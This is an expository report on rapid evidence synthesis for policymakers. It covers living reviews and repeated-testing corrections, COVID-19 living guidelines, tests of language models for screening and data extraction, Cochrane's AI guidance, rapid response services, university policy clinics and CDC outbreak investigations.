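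The team numbers and dates each version and explains what changed. An official who relied on version 4 can then show a court or a legislature what the evidence was at the time, even if the conclusion changed by version 6. The team should also state in the protocol when it will stop updating the review, for example once further studies are unlikely to change the answer or the decision no longer depends on it.

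Teams can keep evidence maps current in the same way. Hollands, Shemilt and Thomas (2026), in *Rapid Exploratory Maps and their potential role in supporting evidence-to-policy dialogues*, describe a map of COVID-19 research that two of them helped maintain for England's health department. Researchers sorted the early records by hand, and the team then used those decisions to train software to automate much of the upkeep. The department has since commissioned a living map of research on e-cigarettes, with updates for five years.

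### Repeated analysis and false positives

The usual threshold for statistical significance carries a 5% risk of a false positive in a single analysis. A living review analyzes its data repeatedly, and each analysis is another chance to find a significant result for a treatment that does nothing. The table shows how the risk grows if every analysis adds the same amount of new data.

| Number of analyses | Chance of at least one false positive |
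|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

Five independent tests would have a 23% chance of at least one false positive. The chance here is 14% because each new analysis includes all the earlier data, so the results tend to be similar.

One correction sets a strict threshold at first and relaxes it as data accumulate. The team starts by working out how many patients one adequate trial would need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 20% to 15%, a trial needs about 1,800 patients. If the team plans five equally spaced analyses, the first comes at 360 patients. Under a common scheme, the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, the team can then declare an effect only if its p-value, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance, is below about 0.000005. The threshold rises to about 0.009 at the third analysis, with 1,080 patients, and about 0.04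 at the last. These thresholds keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5%. A review usually needs more than 1,800 patients, because trials differ from one another in ways that patients within one trial do not.

Reviewers disagree about whether to correct for repeated testing. Cochrane advises against using such corrections for a review's main conclusions, though authors may add them as a secondary analysis if they planned to. A trial's organizers can stop recruiting when a result crosses a boundary, but reviewers don't control which trials other people run or when those trials finish. Officials also need to know how large the benefit probably is and how uncertain that estimate is, and a significance test provides neither. The risk from repeated testing is greatest when a team or a ministry acts on the first significant result. A living review largely avoids this problem if each update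 reports the estimate and its interval and rates the certainty of the evidence.

### Living guidelines during COVID-19

A living guideline adds a panel of experts who turn the updated reviews into recommendations. Australia's National COVID-19 Clinical Evidence Taskforce, which brought together more than 30 health organizations, started one in April 2020 and at first updated it every week. Few questions need weekly updates, but in 2020 doctors were treating patients with drugs that nobody had properly tested for COVID-19. The taskforce stopped updating the guideline when its funding ended in mid-2023. The last version was still available but, like any ordinary review, it became less reliable as new evidence appeared.

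The World Health Organization (WHO) and the medical journal BMJ published the first version of their living guideline on COVID-19 drugs in September 2020. It recommended corticosteroids for severely ill patients. The panel issued new versions when important trial results arrived, usually a few months apart, rather than weekly. In March 2021 it advised doctors to give ivermectin only in clinical trials, months before the Egyptian preprint was withdrawn.

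Some of its recommendations changed direction. In November 2020 the panel advised against the antiviral remdesivir for hospital patients. In April 2022, after new trials, it suggested the drug for patients with milder illness who were at high risk of needing hospital care, and that September it extended the suggestion to severe cases. The panel had fewer trials to work with in 2020, so the change doesn't mean its earlier advice was careless.

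The panel also suggested the antibody sotrovimab for some high-risk patients in January 2022 and recommended strongly against it eight months later. The trials had been sound, but the virus had changed, and laboratory tests indicated that the antibody no longer worked well against newer variants. An ordinary review would have kept reporting the trial results correctly while doctors gave a drug that no longer worked well. Evidence about AI models can become outdated in the same way when a developer replaces the model that researchers tested.

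### Language models as screeners

Older screening software had to learn from records that people had already sorted, so the COVID-19 map began with people screening records by hand. A large language model can sort records using only a written description of what to include, so a team can use one from the first day of a review, or to keep a living review going with fewer staff.

Researchers usually measure screening by sensitivity, the share of relevant studies kept, and specificity, the share of irrelevant ones discarded. The strongest results come from otto-SR, a system developed by a team led by Christian Cao at the University of Toronto. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports a test on 32,357 records from five reviews. The system had a sensitivity of 96.7% and a specificity of 97.9%, compared with 81.7% and 98.1% for graduate-level researchers. At these rates,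 if a search returned 10,000 records and 100 were relevant, the system would miss about 3 relevant studies and the researchers about 18. Each would pass about 200 irrelevant records to the next stage.

Cao's team also used otto-SR to redo and update the 12 reviews in one issue of Cochrane's database. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. With the new data, two results became statistically significant and one stopped being significant. Cao reports that this took two days and estimates that the same work would take people about 12 work-years. Two people checked every discrepancy between otto-SR and the original reviews, and the two days may not include that work. The system used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, according to the UBC Wiki, and both models are now well behind the best available.

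In another test, Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, asked GPT-5 and a specialized program to rank records from Cochrane reviews by how likely they were to qualify. They wanted every eligible study to rank high enough that people could ignore the rest of the list. Some eligible studies ranked low, so Sung and colleagues concluded that people still need to read every abstract. Requiring a program to miss no eligible studies is much stricter than the standard people meet, since a single human screener misses about 13% of relevant studies.

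Models may also help find studies that keyword searches miss. *Using large language models to directly screen electronic databases* reports a test in which a GPT model read every title and abstract in a set of database records to find randomized trials. The model missed none, while Cochrane's standard search filter missed one. Recognizing a randomized trial is easier than judging whether a study fits a policy question, but the approach is promising because ordinary searches miss many of the relevant articles in a database. However, *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* concludes from recent evaluations that language models can write search queries but can't yet search or screen reliably enough on their own.

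Newer models don't guarantee good results on harder material. In *ReviewPilot*, Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested three 2026 models, none of them among the strongest then available, on 5,614 records about four diseases, including Zika and SARS. They scored each system by F1, which combines the share of relevant records found with the share of selections that were correct, and averaged the F1 scores for included and excluded records. The best average was 0.776 out of 1, which isn't comparable with otto-SR's figures but still reflects many wrong decisions. Xue and colleagues had also refined their system using scores from the same records, so its performance on a new topic could be lower.

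### Language models as data extractors

In the otto-SR test, the human researchers were less accurate than most readers would expect. The system extracted 93.1% of 4,495 data points correctly, and the researchers extracted 79.7% correctly. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) reports a smaller difference, with 91% accuracy for people working with a model and 89% for people working alone.

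AI performance varies widely with the material. *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* summarizes a two-year research program in which experts supervised the AI. The values it extracted were 98 to 100% accurate, but it captured only 85 to 98% of the values it should have. It missed more when studies had many subgroups or dense tables. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a health-economics case study, average accuracy was only 73%, and a quarter of the cost figures were wrong. Copying the right number isn't enough for costs, because they also depend on the currency, the year and what the researchers counted.

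A policy team can't assume that its own review will resemble the favorable tests. Kataoka, Takayama and colleagues (2025), in *Automating the data extraction process for systematic reviews using GPT-4o and o3*, found that GPT-4o was 84.4% accurate on one set of studies, and 96.3% accurate on the same set after they adjusted their method. The adjustment may be a real improvement, but a team doing a new review has no known correct answers to guide such an adjustment.

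This problem affects most of the research on these tools. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, examined 229 studies covering 440 tests. In 99.8% of the tests, the researchers did not report setting aside the test data before adjusting their instructions to the model, so they may have tuned it to the same records they later used to test it. The studies also described their protocols and models poorly, yet almost half of the tests came with a claim, usually cautious, that the tool was ready for practical use. High scores from such tests are best read as showing what a tool can achieve after careful tuning.

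### Cochrane's case against full automation

In November 2025 the Cochrane group responsible for rapid review methods advised against fully automating any step of a review. *Responsible Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Rapid Reviews* (Gartlehner, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues, 2025) requires a person to verify all AI output and make the final decisions. Review authors must name the tools in their protocol and document the model version and instructions they used.

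The first is error. Gartlehner and colleagues cite a review of earlier tests in which AI tools made wrong screening decisions in a median of 10% of cases and wrong data extractions in 14%. These figures alone are no longer a strong reason to avoid AI tools. A person screening alone misses a similar share of relevant studies, and *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) puts human errors in data extraction at around 15% of items. The otto-SR results, from models that are already old, are better than both the earlier AI results and the human ones.

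The range of those errors is a better reason for caution. Wrong screening decisions ran from 0 to 29% and wrong extractions from 4 to 31%, and a team doesn't know in advance where its own review will fall. A model's errors may also be less random than a person's, because a model that misunderstands one kind of report may discard every such report in the search. Hollands and colleagues warn that a good overall score can hide poor results on studies that use another discipline's vocabulary or on government reports with short abstracts, and policy reviews rely on both.

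Gartlehner and colleagues also worry about invented data and references. ReviewPilot checks for some of this by requiring the model to quote the passage behind each value, then searching the paper for the quotation. Xue and colleagues note that a match shows only that the passage exists, and it may not support the value. Such a check would not have caught the Egyptian ivermectin trial, because a model that copied the report's numbers accurately would have passed.

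Their last argument, that people must remain accountable, doesn't depend on how accurate the models are. Somebody has to answer criticism of a review and correct its errors. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point on behalf of four organizations, including the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, so it covers environmental reviews too. But accountability is a stronger reason to require a named author who vouches for the review than to require a person to approve every record. An author could accept responsibility after checking a well-chosen sample, just as ministers accept responsibility for work they have not personally inspected.

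For now, the best use of a model is to recheck the work of a single reviewer, which the Cochrane group encourages. Suppose one person screens 10,000 records, 100 of them relevant, and misses 13 relevant studies. A model that catches nine in ten of those would leave only one or two missed. With a specificity of 98%, it would also flag about 200 irrelevant records, which a person could read in a few hours. The real gain would probably be smaller, because vague abstracts are likely to mislead both the person and the model. Still, a rapid review team would get much of the benefit of a second screener with little extra work.

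Cochrane is running its own trial of whether it can rely on such tools. In *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*, Gartlehner explains that the trial compares two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, with ordinary methods on 10 to 15 updates of real Cochrane reviews. Cochrane chose the two from 48 submissions. The organizers can drop a tool that performs badly and add a new one without starting again, which suits a technology that changes faster than an ordinary trial can finish. They will drop a screening tool if its sensitivity is below 80% or the upper bound of its confidence interval is below 95%, and a data extraction tool if it makes major errors in more than 3% of cases.

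The human researchers in the otto-SR test scored 81.7%, which would barely have cleared the lower of the two screening limits. The trial will also run each fully automated task ten times in a day to see whether a tool finds the same studies each time. Gartlehner disclosed that RTI International, one of the institutions where he works, has invested in the company behind Nested Knowledge. According to the University for Continuing Education Krems, the project was due to end on 30 November 2026.

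### Trials inside government

Policy reviews often address broad questions, and British experience with AI tools on such questions is mixed. In early 2024 the Behavioural Insights Team, a research company, had one researcher write a rapid review with AI tools and another write one without them, both on how the spread of technology affects growth and productivity. The company's *AI-assisted vs human-only evidence review* reports that the AI-assisted version took 23% less time overall. But its first draft was weaker and needed 27.5 hours of revision, compared with 18.25 hours for the other, according to PublicTechnology's *Government reveals AI vs human tests for policy reports but who won* (2025).

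The two reviews cited 38 sources between them and had only four in common. Each review had only one researcher, so it is unclear how much of this difference came from the AI tools. Two people working without AI might also have chosen quite different sources for such a broad question. With or without AI, a rapid review of this kind reports only a selection of the evidence.

A larger pilot took place at Knowledge for Development and Diplomacy (K4DD), a service that answers research questions for the British foreign ministry. Avis, Ball and colleagues (2026) report in *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools* that ten researchers tried three tools (a general chatbot, a research assistant and a program for systematic reviews) on 19 pieces of work between October 2024 and April 2025. Fifteen of the pieces were rapid reviews for which the researcher had six days. The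 researchers judged the tools ideal for 4 pieces, tolerable for 1, superficial for 11 and of no use for 3.

The tools helped most at the start, when researchers were learning about a topic and clarifying the question. Comments on speed were mostly positive or mixed, but comments on quality were more often negative than positive. The tools did poorly on complex questions about new or little-studied topics, which are the questions the ministry tends to ask. The research assistant also favored highly cited papers, typically by academics in richer countries, which is a serious weakness in a service that advises on development. K4DD's own summary, *AI and Rapid Evidence Reviews* (June 2026), also concludes that AI's contribution is currently limited.

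That conclusion is already somewhat dated. The chatbot used models such as GPT-4, and the pilot ended more than a year before K4DD published the summary. Avis and colleagues mention two tests by Haman and Školník, who found in 2023 that two thirds of the papers ChatGPT cited did not exist and advised against using it. Two years later, Haman and Školník tested it with its Deep Research feature and strongly recommended it. The pilot's rules also limited what the tools could do, because researchers could not upload documents or use AI to write text.

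The pilot measured the researchers' opinions, and nobody compared the finished reviews with versions written without AI, so it is better evidence about how the tools fit into an existing service than about how accurate they are. One finding about that fit probably still holds. The researchers tried to add the systematic review program to their regular mpox research summaries but failed because they had designed the process around manual work. Avis and colleagues think a process built around the program from the start might have worked.

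Officials are also trying simpler tools. Britain's Department for Business and Trade built a prototype that takes a research question, searches a large database and returns a table of relevant papers. The department's *Transforming Rapid Evidence Assessments with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes a user who said the tool gives "a solid evidence base within minutes". The department reported users' enthusiasm but no test of which papers the tool missed, the error users would be least likely to notice.

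### Settling the question with a rapid map

The researchers at K4DD found AI most useful before the review itself began. For this stage, Hollands and colleagues propose the rapid exploratory map, which researchers make in days or weeks to help officials decide what to ask. A conventional evidence map can take months, and the team usually publishes it. A rapid exploratory map can be less accurate because it is a working document for discussions between researchers and officials.

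The researchers meet the officials to agree on a deliberately broad topic. An information specialist then runs a wide search of a few sources. A person and a language model each screen the same sample of more than 100 records. If the model rarely rejects records that the person accepted, it screens the rest and sorts them by features such as study type and population. At a second meeting, the researchers show officials how much evidence exists on each part of the topic, and together they narrow the question. The researchers then start writing the protocol for the review.

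England's health department commissioned the living map on e-cigarettes mainly to follow research on health effects. The initial search for the rapid map found about 14,000 records. More than 1,200 concerned health effects, and over 1,000 covered related topics such as trends in use, which helped officials consider a wider scope. Borderline records also led officials to make decisions they might otherwise have faced halfway through the work. They chose to include other products, such as nicotine pouches, and to exclude laboratory studies of cells.

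In a second case, officials wanted evidence on AI tools for administrative work in doctors' practices. The map showed at least ten times as much research on clinical uses as on administrative ones. After discussing this, the officials kept their focus on administrative work, knowing that they were leaving out the larger body of research.

The main weakness is that the sample used to check the model is small. If about a tenth of the records are relevant, a sample of 100 would contain about ten relevant ones. A model that finds all ten could still be missing up to about a quarter of the relevant records in the full set. A larger sample would reduce that uncertainty but take more of the few days available. Hollands and colleagues suggest targeted searches to check any pattern that would drive a major decision, such as an apparent lack of evidence.

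They also describe newer software that can produce a map from a plain question with almost no human involvement, perhaps within minutes. So far, the only evidence that these maps improve reviews is the researchers' own recollections of the two cases. Current guidance on responsible AI use allows maps of unproven accuracy only for exploratory and supplementary purposes. A ministry could therefore use one to decide what its review should cover, but it would have to establish that the map was accurate before using gaps in the map to decide which new research to fund.

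## Rapid response services and policy clinics

After a rapid map helps officials settle on a question, finding and briefing a new team to answer it takes time they may not have, so some governments and universities keep a team ready. A rapid response service is a standing team that answers officials' questions with short evidence summaries by an agreed deadline. A policy clinic is a standing unit, usually at a university, in which supervised students or staff do research for an outside client. Unlike most research, the work of both starts with a client's question.

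In a rapid response service, professional researchers do the work, and colleagues or outside experts check it. In a clinic, students do most of the work and an instructor checks it. Services mainly answer questions from government departments, although one in Ontario mainly serves community groups. Clinics work for both kinds of client. The client usually sets the deadline for a service, while a clinic has to fit the work into the academic year.

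Summaries from rapid response services also differ from rapid reviews. Wilson, Lavis and Gauvin (2015), in *Developing a rapid-response program for health system decision-makers in Canada*, explain that a rapid review usually takes several months and combines individual studies of one option's effects. Their program at the McMaster Health Forum takes no more than 30 working days, relies mainly on existing systematic reviews, and also accepts questions about how serious a problem is or how to put a policy into practice.

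### From question to answer

Suppose a health minister has ten working days to tell parliament whether to let pharmacists give vaccinations, and an adviser phones the service. Research can't settle what the minister should do, so the staff and the adviser first agree on questions it can answer, such as whether vaccination by pharmacists raises coverage and whether it causes more errors than vaccination by nurses.

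*Feasibility of a rapid response mechanism to meet policymakers' urgent needs* (Mijumbi, Oxman and colleagues, 2014) describes how a service at Makerere University in Uganda screens requests. Staff turn away questions on subjects they don't cover, and questions that can wait more than 28 days, and suggest a better source. They never finished five of their first 65 requests, partly because some people were passing on a question for a superior who wasn't available to clarify it.

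The McMaster program offers answers in 3, 10 or 30 working days. A client with a very short deadline might get only a list of relevant research, while one with more time might get a short synthesis or a detailed summary. Ugandan policymakers gave the service 13 days on average, but one wanted an answer within 24 hours and another within 48.

The staff then look for existing systematic reviews, which probably saves them the most time. *Evaluation of an HIV-specific rapid response service for community-based organisations in Ontario* (Camilleri, Gogolishvili and colleagues, 2019) describes how staff there move on to individual studies and reports only if the reviews don't cover the question. If the topic is still too broad, they persuade the client to accept fewer questions or a shorter search period.

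A rapid response service works only if other researchers have already done the underlying studies. When COVID-19 reached Quebec, the teams advising its health system at first found almost no solid studies, and soon so many that a summary could be nearly obsolete by the time they finished it (McSween-Cadieux, Lane and colleagues, 2024, *Production and use of rapid responses during the COVID-19 pandemic in Quebec*).

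In Ontario, at least one staff member screens the results and extracts the findings. The finished document gives three to five key messages, a summary of the research and notes on how it applies locally. Uganda's briefs are usually no longer than four pages. In *Policymaker experiences with rapid response briefs to address health-system and technology questions*, Mijumbi-Deve, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2017) asked eight Ugandan policymakers to comment aloud while an interviewer took them through a sample brief. All eight found the briefs credible, mainly because of the institutions behind them, whose logos appeared on the front page. A small box on the second page described how staff had prepared the brief, but readers easily missed it. They apparently judged the brief by who had produced it, which is reasonable for busy officials but gives a respected institution little reason to explain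 its methods.

Clients of both services wanted recommendations, but neither service provides them. Camilleri and colleagues argue that a recommendation would depend on the staff's own values. In the pharmacist example, research might show that coverage rises by three percentage points, but it is up to the minister to decide whether that is worth a dispute with the nurses' union. Many of Quebec's responses did include recommendations, and officials there wanted them to be specific and feasible.

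Uganda's service sends its drafts to local and international experts for review. If the deadline is under five days, a senior researcher at the service reviews the draft instead, and the official receives it while an outside reviewer is still working. Staff promise to send a corrected version if the outside reviewer's comments differ substantially. This is a sensible compromise, though a minister may already have spoken on the basis of the first version.

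Checks were less thorough in Quebec. McSween-Cadieux and colleagues examined 128 rapid responses and found that 66% had internal review and 27% had outside review. The teams reported assessing the quality of the underlying studies in only 16%. Almost all the documents warned that the team had worked quickly, but only 17% discussed the limits of the methods. A standard warning doesn't help an official decide how far to trust a particular document.

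Uganda's service delivered 53 of its first 65 answers on time and seven late. Late reviews and sending briefs through third parties, such as secretaries, caused some of the delays. Staff asked each client how they had used the brief, once on delivery and again a month later. Other services wait longer to follow up. Most of the evidence on whether the advice mattered comes from these conversations.

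### What officials did with the answers

The main evidence on influence comes from five places.

| Place | Who runs it | Main clients | Evidence on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Sax Institute | Health departments and agencies | Interviews about 139 reviews |
| Uganda | Makerere University | Health ministry | Questions before and after 65 requests |
| Chile | Health minister's office | Ministry departments | List of the first year's 23 requests |
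| Ontario | Nonprofit HIV network | AIDS charities and other community groups | 24 interviews and 18 follow-ups |
| Quebec | Eight public health and research bodies | Health ministry and regional authorities | 12 interviews with users |

The Australian program, Evidence Check, is the largest. A broker helps a health agency write down the decision it faces and the question it wants answered, and researchers then write a review in a few weeks to a few months. Moore, Redman and colleagues (2018), in *Do policy-makers find commissioned rapid reviews useful?*, counted 150 eligible reviews from January 2006 to June 2015 and interviewed the lead official for 139 of them. Agencies had used 134 reviews, or 89% of those eligible and 96% of those with an interview. Most agencies had used a review more than once, making 338 uses in total. Moore and colleagues classed 51.5% of the uses as instrumental,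 44.1% as conceptual and 4.4% as symbolic.

The 96% is less impressive than it looks because Moore and colleagues counted thinking about the findings, or passing them on, as use. An agency that had paid for a review and spent hours of staff time on it was very likely to do at least that much.

The low share of symbolic use depends on how the researchers sorted the answers. They classed confirming what officials already thought (13 cases) as conceptual use, and informing stakeholders or the public (27 cases) as instrumental use. Counting both groups as symbolic would raise the share to 16%. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that some officials who said they were informing people may have been trying to persuade them.

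Institute staff wrote the study, and the interviews also served as the institute's own quality checks. The team chose not to contact the agency in a few politically sensitive cases, which may have been the ones where officials were most likely to shelve a review or use it as political cover.

Moore and colleagues also searched online, found 82 further signs of use, and concluded that the interviews had probably understated use. About half of the 82 were on websites, in online media reports or on social media. Only seven were in new or revised policy or program documents, which are better evidence of an effect on a decision.

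The Ugandan study had a better design because staff questioned officials before preparing each brief. They asked what the official thought the answer was, how confident they were, and what they would do without the brief. Officials were confident of their answer to only 7 of the 65 questions. After reading the briefs, they changed their answer to 43 questions (66%) and their planned action on 30 (46%). They kept their original plan on 25 and gave no response on the other 10.

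The staff recorded officials' views in advance, so officials could not easily claim later that they had agreed with the brief all along. But the people asking the questions also ran the service, and officials may have wanted to please them. The changed plans were also only intentions, and nobody followed up to see what happened. Officials felt confident or very confident about 42 of the 43 changed answers, which is good only if the evidence justified that much confidence.

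Quebec's officials gave a different account from Australia's. They said rapid responses most often helped them think a decision through without directly changing it. The second most common use was to confirm, defend or reconsider something they were already doing. One official described using them to support a position against politicians who wanted to lift restrictions too quickly. Some responses led to action, such as buying equipment, and some arrived too late to matter. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common each use was, and officials may behave differently in a pandemic, but they are a reason to doubt that only 4% of the use in Australia was symbolic.

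Staff of the Ontario service interviewed 24 of the 25 people whose requests they had completed in 2014 or 2015, and interviewed 18 of them again six months later. All 18 could name a project or service that the answer had helped them develop, though some had trouble remembering the details. Three had used the answer to seek funding, and two had used it to confirm that an existing program matched the research. Two organizations, one of them the network that runs the service, accounted for almost 30% of the 102 answers published between 2009 and 2016, so the people who came back most often were also those most likely to be enthusiastic.

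*The Evidence-Informed Policy Network (EVIPNet) in Chile* (Mansilla, Herrera and colleagues, 2017) reports that Chile's rapid response service answered 23 questions in its first year, each in under 20 working days, on subjects including a tax on sugary foods, menthol cigarettes and daylight saving time. The median was seven working days, but only two of the listed times aren't multiples of five, so some may be planned deadlines rather than measured times. Mansilla and colleagues consider the service the ministry's most valued use of research. Three of the answers led to formal discussions with doctors, patients and academics, but the paper doesn't report whether any decision changed.

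None of these five studies compared a service's answers with later, fuller reviews, so it is unknown how reliable the answers are. Tests of shortened reviews are only a rough guide to their reliability, because a service summarizes existing reviews instead of shortening the search for new studies.

### A stronger test

Almost all of this evidence consists of clients describing their own behavior, usually to the people who had helped them. A better test would need a comparison group. Services often can't answer everyone, so they could easily form one from the clients they can't help. McMaster's program had funding for only four answers a year. Wilson and colleagues suggest that a service with too many requests could give priority to urgent ones or to clients who hadn't used it recently.

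A service could instead use a lottery to choose which officials, among those with similarly urgent requests, get a brief before they decide and which get it afterward. Before the draw, every official would write down the decision they intended to make. Someone who didn't know which officials had received a brief in time would then compare the final decisions with those intentions. A separate team could write full reviews on a sample of the questions to check whether the briefs were right and whether officials had moved toward the better-supported option.

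The test would need more requests than most services receive. Suppose 46% of officials change course after receiving a brief, as in Uganda, and 20% would have done so without one. A study would need about 50 requests in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At Uganda's early rate, 100 requests would take more than three years to arrive, so several services would probably have to run the lottery together.

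### University clinics

The University of California, Davis runs a clinic for environmental agencies and organizations. According to UC Davis' *Policy Clinic*, clients propose projects by mid-September, and teams of four or five second-year master's students work on them for two academic quarters. Each team meets weekly with a supervisor from the client organization, and an instructor oversees the project. For 2026–27, the final product is due on 11 June, so a client who applied at the September deadline would wait almost nine months, longer than a typical rapid review takes. A clinic like this suits problems that an agency can anticipate, such as a management plan due for renewal.

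The Policy Clinic at the University of Minnesota's Center for Science, Technology, and Environmental Policy works with community organizations and other nonprofits whose missions match its own goals of environmental, energy and climate justice. It writes policy briefs, analyzes data, and helps its partners respond to regulators, write grant applications and plan advocacy campaigns. Without this help, a neighborhood group fighting a polluter would often have no consultants of its own to answer the company's. But officials should read a brief the clinic writes for such a group as part of the group's case.

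In 2024 Washington State's legislature created an AI task force under the attorney general, with its first report due that December. According to the University of Washington School of Law, the attorney general's office asked the school's Technology Law and Public Policy Clinic for background research, especially on court cases involving AI. Eight students divided the work under a professor, Jevan Hutson. One summarized civil rights laws and how governments enforce them. Another built a spreadsheet of state AI bills that had passed, failed or been vetoed. Others looked at foreign regulation and at harms such as wrongful arrests after faulty facial recognition.

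They finished the first part in one quarter, in time for the report. The task force needed the help because state legislatures considered 693 AI bills in 2024, up from 191 the year before, according to the task force's *Inaugural Report* (2024), which the attorney general's office published.

UW Law says the students had a "tremendous" effect on the report, but the evidence it gives is a note of thanks in a footnote to an appendix surveying AI laws elsewhere. The report's only recommendation was about AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and the supporting evidence came mainly from investigators, child-protection groups and legislative testimony.

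The task force went on to make eleven recommendations in all. By July 2026, legislators had introduced bills on eight of them and enacted four in whole or in part (Washington State Attorney General's Office, 2026). In GeekWire's *As Washington state's AI task force winds down* (2026), officials say that narrow measures passed because the harm to consumers was clearer, while broader ones met opposition from the technology industry and drew less public interest. The clinic may have helped legislators understand the subject, but these results can't show whether it did.

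Work on AI law also goes out of date quickly. The students' appendix gave prominence to Colorado's 2024 AI act, the first comprehensive state AI law, but by the spring of 2026 Colorado had repealed it and passed a milder one. A list of AI laws therefore needs a date and someone to maintain it after the students have moved on.

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) also runs "AI policy clinics," which UMass (2025) describes as free semester-long courses, with 400 places and more than 1,500 applications in an earlier round. Participants analyze opportunities for public comment, assess countries' AI policies for CAIDP's own index and take a 50-question exam to earn a certificate. Their work is mostly for CAIDP itself, so the clinics are closer to training courses that also produce research than to a service that answers clients' questions. They may increase the number of people who can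 do policy research, but an official couldn't send them an urgent question.

There is very little evidence about outcomes for any of the four clinics. Their descriptions cover what students do and what clients receive, but not whether the work was accurate or changed a decision. Clinics also exist to teach, and one could teach well without affecting policy.

### What a £2,336 review costs

The best-documented case of student work for government is a set of reviews that doctoral students and junior researchers drafted during a week-long residential course in a hotel. Reed, Stewart and colleagues (2022) describe the project in *A new way to synthesise evidence for policy*. They first asked officials at the environment ministry, the food regulator and similar bodies what evidence they needed on food and farming. They then trained the researchers and helped them write a paper and a policy brief.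 The plan allowed three months from question to finished product, and most attendees finished a first draft within the week.

The program produced eleven evidence syntheses and policy briefs, though many participants produced nothing, partly because of the pandemic. The £2,336 per review covers the training, the hotel and open-access fees for two articles, but not project management or, apparently, the trainees' own time. It isn't comparable to the usual estimate of £100,000 for a systematic review, which is probably mostly the cost of researchers' time. A government can get reviews for about the lower price if a university wants to train people anyway and will bear most of the cost, but it couldn't buy them from a contractor at that price.

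### When the client chooses the question

The most serious objection to both formats is that a client who chooses the question also influences the answer. Suppose an environment ministry that doesn't want to ban a pesticide asks whether voluntary agreements reduce its use. The team may find that they cut it by about 5%. If the ministry had asked which measures reduce use most, the same team might have found that bans cut it several times as much. The team's brief would contain no errors, and the minister could quote it accurately to defend a weak policy.

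Ugandan officials warned that nobody should "twist" evidence to suit their needs. The way rapid response services work makes such twisting easier. Australian agencies pay for their reviews, help write the question and comment on the draft. Chile's service sits in the minister's office, and that office asked 6 of the service's first 23 questions.

Supporters reply that clients have to take part for the answer to be useful. Moore and colleagues think that working out the question together may be one reason Australian agencies used so many of their reviews. Quebec's experience supports this view, because teams there often couldn't reach the officials who had requested the work, and some regional officials found that the responses rarely answered their questions. Briefs prepared without the client would probably be neutral but unusable.

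Rules can also limit the client's influence. Wilson and colleagues proposed that McMaster's program charge users no fees, check for conflicts of interest, base its findings on research rather than on the views of the person asking, and publish every summary. The program later made an exception to the first rule by accepting requests from outside Ontario if the client covered the cost. Wilson and colleagues also proposed that the summaries not name the government that had asked. Anonymity encourages officials to ask awkward questions, but it makes it harder for outsiders to notice when a government asks only convenient ones.

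These rules protect the answer much better than they protect the choice of question. Services could also publish the client's original question next to the final one, with a sentence on the main alternatives that the brief does not cover. In the pesticide example, readers would then see that nobody had looked at bans. This would take a few minutes, and the client could still ask whatever it liked. It wouldn't help if the ministry kept the brief to itself, so publishing the brief, even some months later, matters more than any other rule.

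### Uneven student work

Clients also worry that student work varies in quality. The worry is reasonable, but nobody in these cases measured the variation. Professional researchers make mistakes too. In the otto-SR test, for example, graduate-level researchers extracted only about 80% of data points correctly.

Clinics rely on supervision. At UC Davis, each client must assign a senior person for the whole project, so someone who knows the subject sees the work every week. This probably catches misunderstandings early, but it takes staff time that a client facing an urgent decision may not have. An instructor overseeing several teams is also unlikely to recheck every source. In the food and farming program, the more common problem was that participants didn't finish, so a client with a fixed deadline should plan for that as carefully as for mistakes.

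The choice of task probably matters more than the choice of students. The Washington students' work was easy to check. A lawyer in the attorney general's office could look up in a minute or two whether a bill had passed, and one wrong row in the spreadsheet would not affect the others. A judgment about whether a body of research supports a ban is much harder to check, because a reader would have to repeat much of the work. Even with simple tasks, a clinic could ask a second student to redo a tenth of the entries without seeing the first student's answers. If the two often disagreed, the instructor could have the rest redone before the client relied on it.

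## Outbreak investigations and weather attribution

Rapid response services and policy clinics mostly summarize existing research. When dozens of people in one town fall ill for no obvious reason, or a heatwave breaks records by several degrees, officials need new findings because there is no existing research on the event to summarize. Investigators from public health agencies collect data on site and sometimes have a first answer within a day. Climate scientists can estimate in about a week how much climate change altered a particular heatwave. Both groups can work this fast only because they prepare long before the event.

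### How an Epi-Aid works

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) investigates urgent health problems through epidemic-assistance investigations, or Epi-Aids. *Epidemic Assistance by the Epidemic Intelligence Service* (Coronado, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes the procedure. A state health department, a federal agency or a foreign health ministry invites CDC to help. A short form then records the problem, the place, the people involved and the objectives. The team typically includes at least one officer of the Epidemic Intelligence Service (EIS) from outside the area, and a specialist at CDC headquarters supervises. The EIS is a two-year program, founded in 1951, that trains doctors, nurses, veterinarians and other scientists to investigate outbreaks. Officers spend about 95% of their training on the job, so CDC always has people who can leave at short notice.

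CDC can't start an Epi-Aid without an invitation, and some states did not want its help. Thacker, Stroup and Sencer (2011), in *Epidemic Assistance by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention*, found no Epi-Aids in New York State between 1946 and 1955. The state's health officer reportedly said, "I don't want any of Langmuir's storm troopers in New York," referring to Alexander Langmuir, who founded the EIS. The rule leaves some outbreaks without federal help, but it also means that the officials who receive the advice asked for it.

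*Evolution of Epidemic Investigations and Field Epidemiology during the MMWR Era* (Brachman and Thacker) describes what the team does on arrival. The investigators meet the local officials and agree on who is in charge and who will speak to the press. They compare the number of cases with the numbers from earlier years to confirm that there is an outbreak, and examine some of the patients to check the diagnosis.

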